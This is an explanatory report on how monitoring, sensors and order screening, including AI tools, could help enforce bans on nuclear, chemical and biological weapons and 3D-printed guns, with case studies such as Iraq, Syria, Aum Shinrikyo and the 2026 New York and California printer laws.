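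Containment makes up for much of this weakness. A plant with few exits, sealed containers and cameras gives a thief few ways to remove plutonium. The seals and cameras can reveal a possible theft without measuring 8,000 kg to within a fraction of a per cent, because they record when somebody opens a container or carries something through a door although the plant has declared no movement.

### Radiation detectors at gates

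Radiation detectors can also monitor those doors and border crossings, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons. Doubling the distance from the source cuts the radiation reaching a detector to a quarter. A detector 2 metres from a lorry therefore receives about 10,000 times as much as one 200 metres away, even before the air absorbs some of it. Soil, buildings and cosmic rays produce background radiation that doesn't weaken with distance from the lorry, so the lorry's signal soon becomes too faint to distinguish from it.

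A gate solves most of this problem by bringing the vehicle close to the detector and letting guards hold it there for a longer measurement. Dense cargo may still absorb some of the radiation. Plutonium is easier to detect than uranium because it emits neutrons at a fairly high rate, whereas inspectors often need an outside neutron source to measure uranium. Gates also produce false alarms, because some ceramics and patients who have recently had certain medical treatments are slightly radioactive. Guards can usually resolve these alarms by identifying the isotope, but someone has to stop the vehicle to do so.

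Radiation detectors can make quite fine distinctions at close range and with the owner's cooperation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A detector across town could not have done this, so a network covering a whole city would need a great many detectors. An enforcement AI should therefore put its radiation detectors where material has to pass, and use other evidence to find a hidden plant.

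### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while secretly running an extensive nuclear programme, which included electromagnetic enrichment of uranium. Inspectors largely missed the programme, and it came to light only in 1991, the year of the Gulf War. Allison and Herzog attribute the failure to the focus on declared sites and materials, which left gaps for undeclared sites and purchases abroad.

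Better accounting would not have prevented the failure. A state can correctly report every gram at its declared plants while enriching other uranium elsewhere. The IAEA distinguishes between a declaration's correctness and its completeness, and the balance equation tests only correctness. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s exposed the same weakness.

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency started a reform called Programme 93+2. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing legal powers, such as taking environmental samples at places that inspectors were already entitled to visit. The changes that required new powers led to the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol gave inspectors more ways to look for a hidden plant, but only in countries whose governments had agreed to it.

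States have continued to hide nuclear work since then. Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy water facilities became public in 2002, and in 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria. Allison and Herzog add that the discovery of an illicit supply network run by Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan led investigators to examine trade and shipping records more closely.

The IAEA's conclusions show how much harder it is to establish completeness. Of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2025, 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of these, El Balad reports, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could say so only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared, though this didn't mean it suspected them. More than half of the world's states therefore lacked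 the stronger assurance, which is the one an enforcement AI would most need to provide.

### What AI does now

AI already helps with several kinds of nuclear monitoring, mostly by sorting data for human analysts. Commercial satellites photograph the same places daily, and some carry thermal sensors that may reveal heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. According to Allison and Herzog, software that combines thermal images with AI has shown early promise, but autonomous detection remains difficult because states disguise signs of nuclear activity.

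Xinhua reported that the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, or about eight a day, which a small team could study by eye. Software would help more if the agency wanted to search whole countries for undeclared nuclear plants, but it would also have to rule out a very large number of ordinary factories.

Surveillance video suits automation better. If all of the IAEA's cameras ran continuously, they would produce about 12 million hours of footage a year, nearly all of it showing nothing of interest. Software needs no knowledge of nuclear engineering to flag movement at a time when the operator has declared none, and an inspector can then look at that clip. The agency is also trying out "digital twins", which are computer models of facilities. Software can compare a model's predictions with readings from the real facility.

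Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping records to find illicit purchases. This could reveal a secret plant while a state is still buying the equipment, before there is any enriched uranium to detect. Illicit purchases are hard to identify because many of the parts also have ordinary industrial uses.

Seismic monitoring is another established use. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and combines data on ground vibrations with data on underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. It aims to detect at least 90 per cent of one-kilotonne nuclear explosions. But it can detect a test only after somebody has built a bomb, and a state might build a simple weapon without testing it.

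Allison and Herzog give no measured detection or false alarm rates for the AI tools they describe. The 90 per cent figure for nuclear tests is a target for the whole monitoring network and does not show how much the machine learning contributes. The IAEA chooses error rates for its accounting checks in advance, so anyone can calculate what those checks would miss. Before relying on an AI to find hidden plants, an authority would need comparable figures for the software, preferably from tests in which the testers knew what was there.

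### A race between hiding and finding

AI may also help those who want to hide a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the experienced specialists a state would otherwise have to recruit, and that new manufacturing tools could shrink the plants that satellites are used to find. They cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who is more optimistic because states have often struggled to incorporate new technology into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads through ordinary commerce, so a state may already have people who know how to use it. Companies also improve these tools continuously to meet commercial demand, while governments tend to upgrade their detectors after a crisis.

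To explore what might follow, they define a Relative Advantage Index:

**RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)**

P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t, and D is the international community's ability to detect it. In the model, P starts at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, which gives an index of −30. A negative value favours the detectors. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and by 4 more after seven.

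They consider three growth rates for P. In "Limited AI" the evaders' tools double in power about every three years, in "Disruptive AI" every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. For each rate, they test a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years. They also test "opportunism", in which more states try to build a bomb once they see that detection has fallen far behind. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years.

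| Scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if evasion improves slowly, and roughly halves it in the middle case. In the fastest case, it makes almost no difference without opportunism and still leaves the risk at 59 per cent with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that fast, governments would gain more by restricting the tools themselves and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

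All the inputs, such as 20 for a proliferator's ability and 50 for the world's detectors, are assumed index values rather than measurements. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, and report that modest changes to the starting values do not alter the results much. The results depend more on other assumptions.

Without opportunism, the model has 0.05 secret attempts a year. Detection is almost certain while D is well ahead of P, but its probability soon drops to a minimum of 10 per cent once P overtakes D. The expected number of undetected attempts in the table is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years in which P is ahead. In the slowest scenario, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years and is ahead for the remaining 3.7. This gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

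This also explains why the moonshot fails in the fastest scenario. P rises toward 120, but even the improved detectors stop at 82, so they eventually lose as P grows. A different ceiling, or an AI that added another 40 points to D, would reverse the outcome. The model therefore cannot show that detection would fail against rapid progress in AI, because its assumed limit on detection guarantees that result.

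Allison and Herzog write that raising the 10 per cent minimum to 15 per cent would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a fall of only about 6 per cent. Their other estimate, that lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 per cent would raise the number by about a quarter, does fit the formula. They suggest wider environmental sampling as a way to raise the minimum. This would still be worth having, though it would reduce undetected attempts by less than their first estimate implies.

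The rate of 0.05 attempts a year has slightly more evidence behind it. Allison and Herzog count about ten advanced states that could build a bomb but have not, and give each a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They check this against the four serious clandestine efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year, close to the assumed rate. But this counts only discovered programmes, so the true rate is higher if any state has kept one hidden.

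## Watching for chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons projects can fit into small sites and rarely depend on anything as scarce as the material for a nuclear bomb. Pesticide factories use the same reactors, pipes and pumps that an army would use to make a nerve agent, and vaccine makers grow microbes in the same kinds of tanks as a weapons laboratory.

Sensors are also less useful here than for nuclear weapons, because a sealed drum of chemicals or a closed flask of bacteria gives off nothing comparable to the radiation from plutonium. A sensor usually works only if some of the contents escape.

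The accounting also fails in biology, because bacteria multiply. The balance equation for a nuclear plant works only because material can enter or leave but cannot appear from nowhere. Ten doublings turn one cell into about a thousand, and twenty into about a million, so a loss far too small to measure can still matter. Biological inspectors would have no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA looks for. Chemicals don't multiply, and inspectors can at least compare what a plant bought with what it made and sold.

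### Inspecting the chemical industry

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons they have, along with many of their chemical plants. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference, OPCW staff assess these declarations, inspect the declared military and industrial sites, and investigate alleged attacks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors can also test samples for traces of chemical agents and check declarations against trade records. For example, if one country reports selling 50 tonnes of a listed chemical and its customer reports receiving 30, the 20-tonne difference has to be explained.

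The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, including 130 each year at plants that make organic chemicals outside the treaty's three lists. Members have declared more than 4,000 such plants, so at that rate inspectors would need over thirty years to visit each one once. An AI could help them choose which plants to inspect, for instance by looking for those whose purchases do not fit their products. But companies declare only rough production ranges for these plants, so the AI would need more detailed records than the treaty requires.

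The convention also lets a member that suspects another of having undeclared weapons request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory at short notice. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member is publicly known to have requested one in the 29 years the treaty has been in force. A government that did so would be making a serious accusation, might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. An AI could supply better grounds for suspicion, but a government would still have to decide to make the accusation.

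The OPCW has done best with weapons that their owners admitted to having. Ouvry (2026), a company that makes protective clothing, reports that more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles have been destroyed under the organisation's supervision. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in 2023. The owners cooperated, and inspectors could count the munitions and watch the destruction.

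Syria was less cooperative. It declared a stockpile after joining in 2013, but OPCW staff doubted for years that the declaration was complete. The Assad government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that chemical weapons experts from the old regime shared information about one undeclared location in August 2025, and that inspectors visited it after the new authorities provided safety information in January 2026. In May 2026, a team searching other undeclared sites found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

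*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that the OPCW's layers of verification make a covert programme difficult to hide. Inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's declaration, but they found the missing munitions, a few dozen bombs, only after a change of government. Better software would probably not have located them while the country's rulers were determined to hide them.

### A treaty without inspectors

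The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectorate. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, and many Western officials thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union remained a party to the treaty but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

Governments later spent seven years negotiating a verification system, until the Bush administration rejected the proposed text in 2001 (Responsible Statecraft, *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*). American officials argued that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer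 cannot immediately tell medical research from a weapons project.

"Impossible" may be too strong, because an inspector who cannot read a scientist's intentions can still ask why a vaccine plant has ten times the capacity its product needs. The people running a programme on the Soviet scale would have struggled to answer many such questions. Inspectors would be less likely to catch five people in a rented laboratory, because nobody would have declared the laboratory to them.

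Some of the technical obstacles have also shrunk since 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, mentions new opportunities in open-source analysis and in microbial forensics, which helps investigators trace where a microbe came from. But he sees a gap between what is technically possible and what governments will accept.

### The American proposal

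On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he spent less than two minutes on the subject in a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The announcement was still a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

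The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself", and Responsible Statecraft reports that he suggested negotiating it and writing it into international agreements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel was sure that AI would not solve every problem with verification, but urged diplomats to take the opportunity, perhaps by asking for help with less contentious work.

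Later that year, at the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States then held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, during the treaty's annual meeting. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

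The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments compile their reports under the treaty, flag potentially problematic research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his final paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. The Trench, whose author had attended these meetings for 29 years, adds that the speakers sidestepped questions about how to test such a system and keep people's confidence in it. The United States submitted no working paper. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, so it lasted only one day.

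Diplomats returned to verification in 2026 without the AI system. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes clear agreement in February that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up a group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and delegates disagreed about whether every measure had to be legally binding.

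By the end of the August session, they had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, including most of the wording on what the new group might discuss. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports, does not mention the American system. The chair did bring up AI, but as a danger, citing recent work in which AI had designed new viruses. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that, with five negotiating days left, states remained deeply divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology.

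Those five days are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. If the working group reaches agreement and the review conference approves, governments will have a new group to discuss verification, but still no inspectorate or agreed role for AI.

### What data an AI could use

The proposal also left open what the AI would analyse. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) discusses procurement records, satellite images and open sources, and would leave the final judgement on compliance to people. The AI could also analyse scientific papers, genetic databases and social media. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes much of this data as incomplete, dependent on context and easy to misinterpret.

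Another source is the voluntary reports that the treaty invites its members to submit each year on subjects such as their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. AI could compare these reports far faster than a person and detect if a facility disappeared from one year's report. But only 60 of the 189 members have reported every year since 2020, while 53 have not reported at all since then. By mid-2025, 35 had never submitted a report. Smith and colleagues attribute this more to a lack of staff and administrative continuity than to political resistance. Software that treated a missing report as suspicious would therefore tend to flag governments with small bureaucracies, and a government with something to hide could avoid being flagged by filing a report that looked complete.

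Records from inside laboratories would be more useful. Many laboratories keep digital logs of their samples and equipment, and of who enters which room. Drug manufacturers already use AI to look for anomalies in similar records. Inspectors visit only periodically and often have to reconcile such logs by hand. An enforcement AI could check them every day and might notice, for example, that a freezer had been open for an hour when nobody was supposed to be in the building.

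A national government could make access to these logs a condition of a laboratory's licence, but the treaty's members have no such power over each other. Biological monitoring is therefore easier within one country than between countries, at least for laboratories that the authorities know about. It would work less well if the government ran the weapons project and wrote the logs. Smith and colleagues discuss distributed ledgers, which are shared records that reveal later tampering. As they acknowledge in the case of export documents, a ledger would not stop somebody from entering false information.

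Software also needs examples to learn from, but historians know of only a few secret biological programmes, and most of them left paper records or very little at all. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, access to biological data is often restricted, for reasons including security and property rights, and datasets vary in quality. A government could partly make up for this by asking a team to simulate the paper trail of a weapons project and checking whether the software detects it. NTI is pursuing a pilot project on using AI in this area.

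If the software flagged a laboratory abroad, the Biological Weapons Convention has no body that could examine the finding, hear the accused government's reply and send someone to look. Smith and colleagues warn that AI without shared standards could increase disagreement. Russia or China would find an American system especially easy to dismiss, as the United States would a Russian or Chinese one. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, notes that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. The system might still improve how they collect and compare information.

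### Sensors in cities

Physical sensors might reveal weapons that don't show up in records. They can detect either a weapon's production or its release, and governments have spent much more on detecting releases. The US Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003 to detect biological attacks, and installed air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Each sampler drew air through a filter, which staff usually collected once a day. A laboratory then tested the filter for DNA from a small number of dangerous microbes. The result could arrive 12 to 36 hours after a release, which might still let doctors begin treatment before many people fell ill.

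The network cost roughly $80 million a year. By the end of 2014 it had produced about 150 positive results, none of which came from an attack. The laboratories had generally found real DNA from bacteria that live naturally in the environment. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the department lacked reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect the attacks it was built for. The department had already cancelled an automated replacement in 2014, after estimates of its lifetime cost approached $6 billion.

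AI could have helped interpret the results, perhaps by comparing them with weather data and hospital admissions, but it could not have made anyone collect the filters sooner. Even a perfect BioWatch would raise the alarm only after somebody had made and used a weapon. A late alarm can save many lives, but an enforcement AI is supposed to act earlier.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a more mobile way to detect radiation in a programme called SIGMA. In 2016, hundreds of volunteers walked around Washington carrying about a thousand networked, phone-sized detectors. Because the detectors kept moving, one might eventually pass close enough to a source to detect it. The developers brought the price down to about $400 per detector for large orders, so 10,000 would cost about $4 million, and hardware need not be the main expense of covering a city. People would still have to carry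 and maintain the detectors and check the alarms.

In 2018 DARPA started SIGMA+, which added sensors for chemicals, explosives and biological agents. In principle, these sensors could detect vapours from a weapons workshop as well as from an attack. Researchers took chemical and biological sensors to Indianapolis and recorded more than 250 hours of ordinary air in five neighbourhoods to give the software a baseline. Traffic, kitchens, dry cleaners and paint shops release chemicals, and the mixture changes with the wind and the time of day. Tests with harmless substitutes for a threat can then show whether the sensors detect a known source, but they are much less useful for estimating how often the network would miss a real workshop over several years.

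EMPHASIS, a research project funded by the European Union and led by Sweden's defence research agency, began in 2011 and aimed to find places where people were secretly making explosives. Fixed sensors would monitor the air and the sewers for suspicious traces. A control centre would combine their readings to narrow the search to a small area, and a mobile unit with longer-range sensors would then try to find the building. The project built and tested prototypes but did not leave a working network in any city.

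This is probably the most promising of these designs for an enforcement AI, because a weak trace from a sewer can justify a closer look, though not a raid. It works better for explosives and some chemicals than for microbes, since a sealed biological culture may release nothing that a street sensor could detect. Public health laboratories can estimate a district's drug use from its sewage, but finding the household responsible for one unusual trace is much harder because sewage mixes waste from many homes. Many of the chemicals involved also have household uses.

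### What people knew about Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had been working on chemical and biological weapons for about five years and had not been very careful to hide the work.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
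| November 1989 | A lawyer who opposed the sect disappeared with his wife and baby. Relatives found an Aum badge in their home. | Police did not solve the murders until after the 1995 attack. |
| Summer 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell from the sect's building in Tokyo. | The sect refused officials entry. They kept a sample from outside, in which scientists identified anthrax bacteria years later. |
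| September 1993 | Australian customs officers found dangerous chemicals in the luggage of visiting members. | A court fined two of them. |
| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto and injured hundreds. An eighth victim died years later. | Police suspected a local resident who had reported the poisoning. |
| July 1994 | Villagers complained of fumes near the sect's main compound. | Police later had soil from the area tested. By November, scientists had found residues linked to sarin. |
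| January 1995 | A national newspaper reported the residues. | The sect denied making sarin and concealed its plant. Police prepared a raid. |

No single police force saw all of this at the time, because each Japanese prefecture has its own force and the sect operated in several. Officers were also reluctant to investigate a registered religion, partly because Japan's prewar governments had persecuted religious groups. Japan also had no law specifically against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack.

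An AI with access to police, customs and company records could have corrected the first of these failures. The sect bought chemicals through businesses it controlled, and judges hearing a land dispute involving the sect lived near the site of the Matsumoto attack. An investigator with both facts would have had good reason to investigate Aum in the summer of 1994, so software that connected them might have saved four or five months. It might even have prevented the attack if it had flagged the purchases and somebody had been willing to act on them alone.

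By November 1994 the police had physical evidence, and detection was no longer the main problem. They still needed legal grounds for a large search, protective equipment and training to use it. They eventually scheduled a raid for 22 March 1995, but the sect expected it and attacked two days earlier. An AI might have persuaded officials to hurry, but it could not have supplied the missing law or made them less nervous about searching a religious group.

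A biological sensor might have helped in 1993, when the sect tried to spread anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building. The bacteria were a harmless strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill, but a positive air sample could have revealed the project while it was still failing. However, after dozens of alarms caused by natural bacteria, officials might have dismissed the result as another detection of soil bacteria.

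Aum was also unusually conspicuous. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and a large purpose-built plant, and it had quarrelled with its neighbours. A smaller, quieter group would have left much less evidence for the police or an AI to find.

Software could easily have made the mistake in Matsumoto worse. For months, the police and newspapers treated a resident as the likely culprit because he kept chemicals at home, even though his wife was among the most seriously injured. He lived beside the place where the sect released the gas, so a program that ranked people by their chemicals and their distance from the attack would probably have put him at the top of its list. To rank Aum above him, it would have needed the sect's purchase records from other prefectures and an instruction to look that far away.

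## Machines and suppliers that refuse forbidden orders

Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals from ordinary companies through businesses it controlled. A supplier who asked what the chemicals were for might have delayed the project long before anyone tested the soil. Checking an order has an advantage over using a sensor because the customer has to state what they want, and the check happens before anyone has made anything. A mistaken refusal usually delays and annoys an honest customer, which is much less harmful than a mistaken police raid.

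Such checks, known as order screening, work best when only a few companies supply the product, because a customer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't check. The order must also contain enough information to identify a forbidden item. If a machine does the checking, it must be hard for its owner to alter it or replace it with one that accepts any order.

### Banknotes

Banknotes come close to meeting all of these conditions. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy them, and in 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn found that one such machine reacted to a pattern of five small rings, which many central banks print on their notes. Image-editing software uses a separate system, developed by a group of central banks. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003, and some customers learned of it only when the program refused to open a picture of money. Companies adopt the system voluntarily,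 and the central banks say it cannot track what people do with their computers.

Central banks design banknotes, so they can add a mark for machines to detect. The software can check for that mark instead of assessing whether a picture looks like money, and few other images contain the mark by accident. The check blocks some lawful work. American law, for example, allows people to print pictures of banknotes much larger or smaller than real ones. It also deters casual counterfeiters more than professionals, who can use other equipment.

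Weapons carry no such mark. People who draw up plans for illegal guns don't add a pattern to help machines recognise the design, and viruses don't have one either. Software therefore has to recognise a weapon from its own features, which harmless things may share.

### The New York and California printer laws

In 2026 two American states passed laws to make 3D printers block the printing of guns. Guns are far less destructive than the other weapons discussed here, but the laws are the clearest attempt so far to build a weapons ban into a general-purpose machine.

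Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), defines "firearm blocking technology" as hardware, firmware or other built-in measures that can keep a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or a device that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. New York's definition is nearly the same.

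Under this definition, the printer must block every job, even a replacement cooker knob, until the algorithm clears it. A printer that stopped only when it detected a gun would not comply. If the algorithm ran on a remote server and the connection failed, the printer would presumably have to wait.

The table shows other differences between the two laws. It is based on California's signed text and two New York statutes: the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and *Three-dimensional printers* (2026).

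| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| What they must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames, major components and machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who decides whether it is feasible | A working group of experts | The state's Department of Justice, after ASTM International publishes a standard |
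| Deadline for rules | Nine months after the group's recommendations | 24 months after the department finds a suitable standard |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| Exemptions | Gunsmiths with state and federal licences and the attorney general's written permission | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

ASTM International writes technical standards for industry. California's department must start looking for an ASTM standard by 1 July 2027 and look again every quarter. If it found one immediately and took all the time the law allows, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If it found one only at the end of June 2029, the ban could begin as late as mid-2032. If no standard exists on 1 July 2029, the department may stop looking, and the ban may never begin.

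New York's working group has a year from its first meeting to make recommendations. If it decides that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind. The requirement is expected to take effect in 2029 or later, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*.

Neither law makes people alter the printers they already own. According to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, Californians may also keep using them. But California's signed text bans any sale or "transfer for consideration" of a printer without the technology, with no exception for second-hand machines. After the ban begins, an owner could apparently give away an old printer but not sell it, unless the department adds an exemption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,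 a digital rights group, warns that second-hand sellers in New York could also be liable (EFF, 2026).

The June version of California's bill was stricter than the signed law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of that version, describes civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a public list of approved printers, and a new crime of disabling the software to make guns. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators replaced fixed dates with a timetable that depends on ASTM. They also dropped an exemption for engineering companies. The signed law has no exemption for licensed gun makers either, though the department may create one.

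### Two ways to recognise a gun

To print an object, someone first draws or downloads a three-dimensional model. A program called a slicer cuts the model into thin horizontal layers and turns them into movement instructions. The printer's built-in software, called firmware, carries out these instructions. A check can run in the slicer or in the firmware.

The slicer works with the whole shape, which makes the object easier to recognise. But an owner could avoid the check by switching to another slicer, so the June bill would have required printers that rely on it to accept jobs from a single approved program. A check in the firmware works with any slicer, but it has to recognise a gun from a long list of movements, usually on a small processor. Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* that critics fear the requirement would tie users to the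 manufacturer's software and threaten free firmware maintained by hobbyists.

Wherever the check takes place, software can recognise a gun by comparing the file with known gun designs. New York has authorised a state library of these designs, which may include scans of guns that police have seized. The state may share the library with printer manufacturers and other experts, but must prevent them from passing it on, because a complete collection would be useful to the people the law is meant to stop. California exempts people from civil liability under its law on distributing gun designs if they share the files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

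An exact comparison produces few false alarms, but it misses new designs and many altered ones. The June bill therefore called for regularly updated software that could also detect modified versions of known files.

The alternative is software that judges the shape itself. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared this to an app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that geometric search is "mature" and ready for the task. Such software might catch a gun that isn't in any library, but it might also block harmless objects such as a length of pipe. EFF's Rory Mir gave the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a machine-gun conversion part.

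Makers' publications object that shape is the wrong thing to judge. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that the real issue is what a part is for, and asks how software would tell a gun barrel from a tube. The same difficulty arises with chlorine, but it is less severe with guns. A complete pistol frame has few other uses, so software could probably recognise one quite reliably. A plain tube is ambiguous, and a filter would have to either let it through or block many harmless parts, such as those for plumbing.

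The same shape can also be lawful for one person and unlawful for another. New York lets licensed gunsmiths buy unblocked machines. California's exemption for props depends on how the buyer will use the printer, which a shop cannot know at the time of sale. EFF complained that an earlier version of this exemption suited big studios but left out independent film-makers and people who make their own costumes.

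### Would it prevent many guns?

Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill, reports that the number of 3D-printed guns recovered across 20 cities rose by almost 1,000 per cent over five years. Its report *Leading the Way* (2026) lists recent police seizures in California, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Police chiefs, doctors and teachers' unions backed the bill. Everytown argues that bans and deterrence come too late for teenagers who can print at home a weapon they are too young to buy.

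A large percentage increase does not show what share of illegal guns are printed. Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the Justice Department's report did not separate printed guns from the rest. Many people assemble such guns from mail-order kits, which even a perfect filter on printers would not block. Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that Californian police recover about 11,000 untraceable guns and conversion kits a year, and that law enforcement officials say kits are far more common than printing from scratch.

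The California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that criminals will evade the filter or buy a printer in another state, while everyone else pays more for printers. EFF says that people can build a printer from widely available parts. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports both laws but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work". He called the legislation a political statement more than anything else.

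These critics are probably right about a skilled and determined gun maker. But some of the people in Everytown's cases were teenagers, and a simple filter might stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design and owns an ordinary printer. The June bill allowed for this limit by ruling out any requirement of a zero miss rate. EFF noted that legislators had earlier wanted software that could resist "a technically skilled user" and later asked only for a substantial reduction in foreseeable evasion, which EFF took as an admission that the technology would fail. The later standard could equally be a sensible one, provided that someone measures how many people the filters stop.

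Nobody can measure that yet. Everytown told legislators that the technology already exists, while Lydick, in *From Ukraine's War Effort to U.S. Restrictions*, wrote after both laws had passed that the required filters did not yet exist. Both statements may be fair, because companies sell software that searches for similar shapes, but that software is not a finished printer filter with known error rates on ordinary jobs. Lydick also reports that Cody Wilson, who campaigns for access to gun designs, has released an AI trained on thousands of gun files. If it can produce endless working variations, a library of known designs will fall behind even faster than the lists of nerve agents did.

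The software also burdens people who never print a gun. It has to examine every file, and EFF worries that businesses' unreleased designs could leak if printers send them to a manufacturer or a cloud service. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* reports objections from the electronics company Adafruit on behalf of schools, libraries, hospitals and small firms. Lydick asks what will happen to the thousands of printers already in classrooms. How serious these problems become depends largely on whether the check runs inside the printer and how often it is wrong.

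The courts may also limit such laws. The Senate committee saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, because the bill regulates the sale of machines, not the possession of guns. It was less sure about free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that computer code for printing guns has constitutional protection only if it expresses ideas. No court has decided whether a state may force a manufacturer to install software that blocks forbidden orders.

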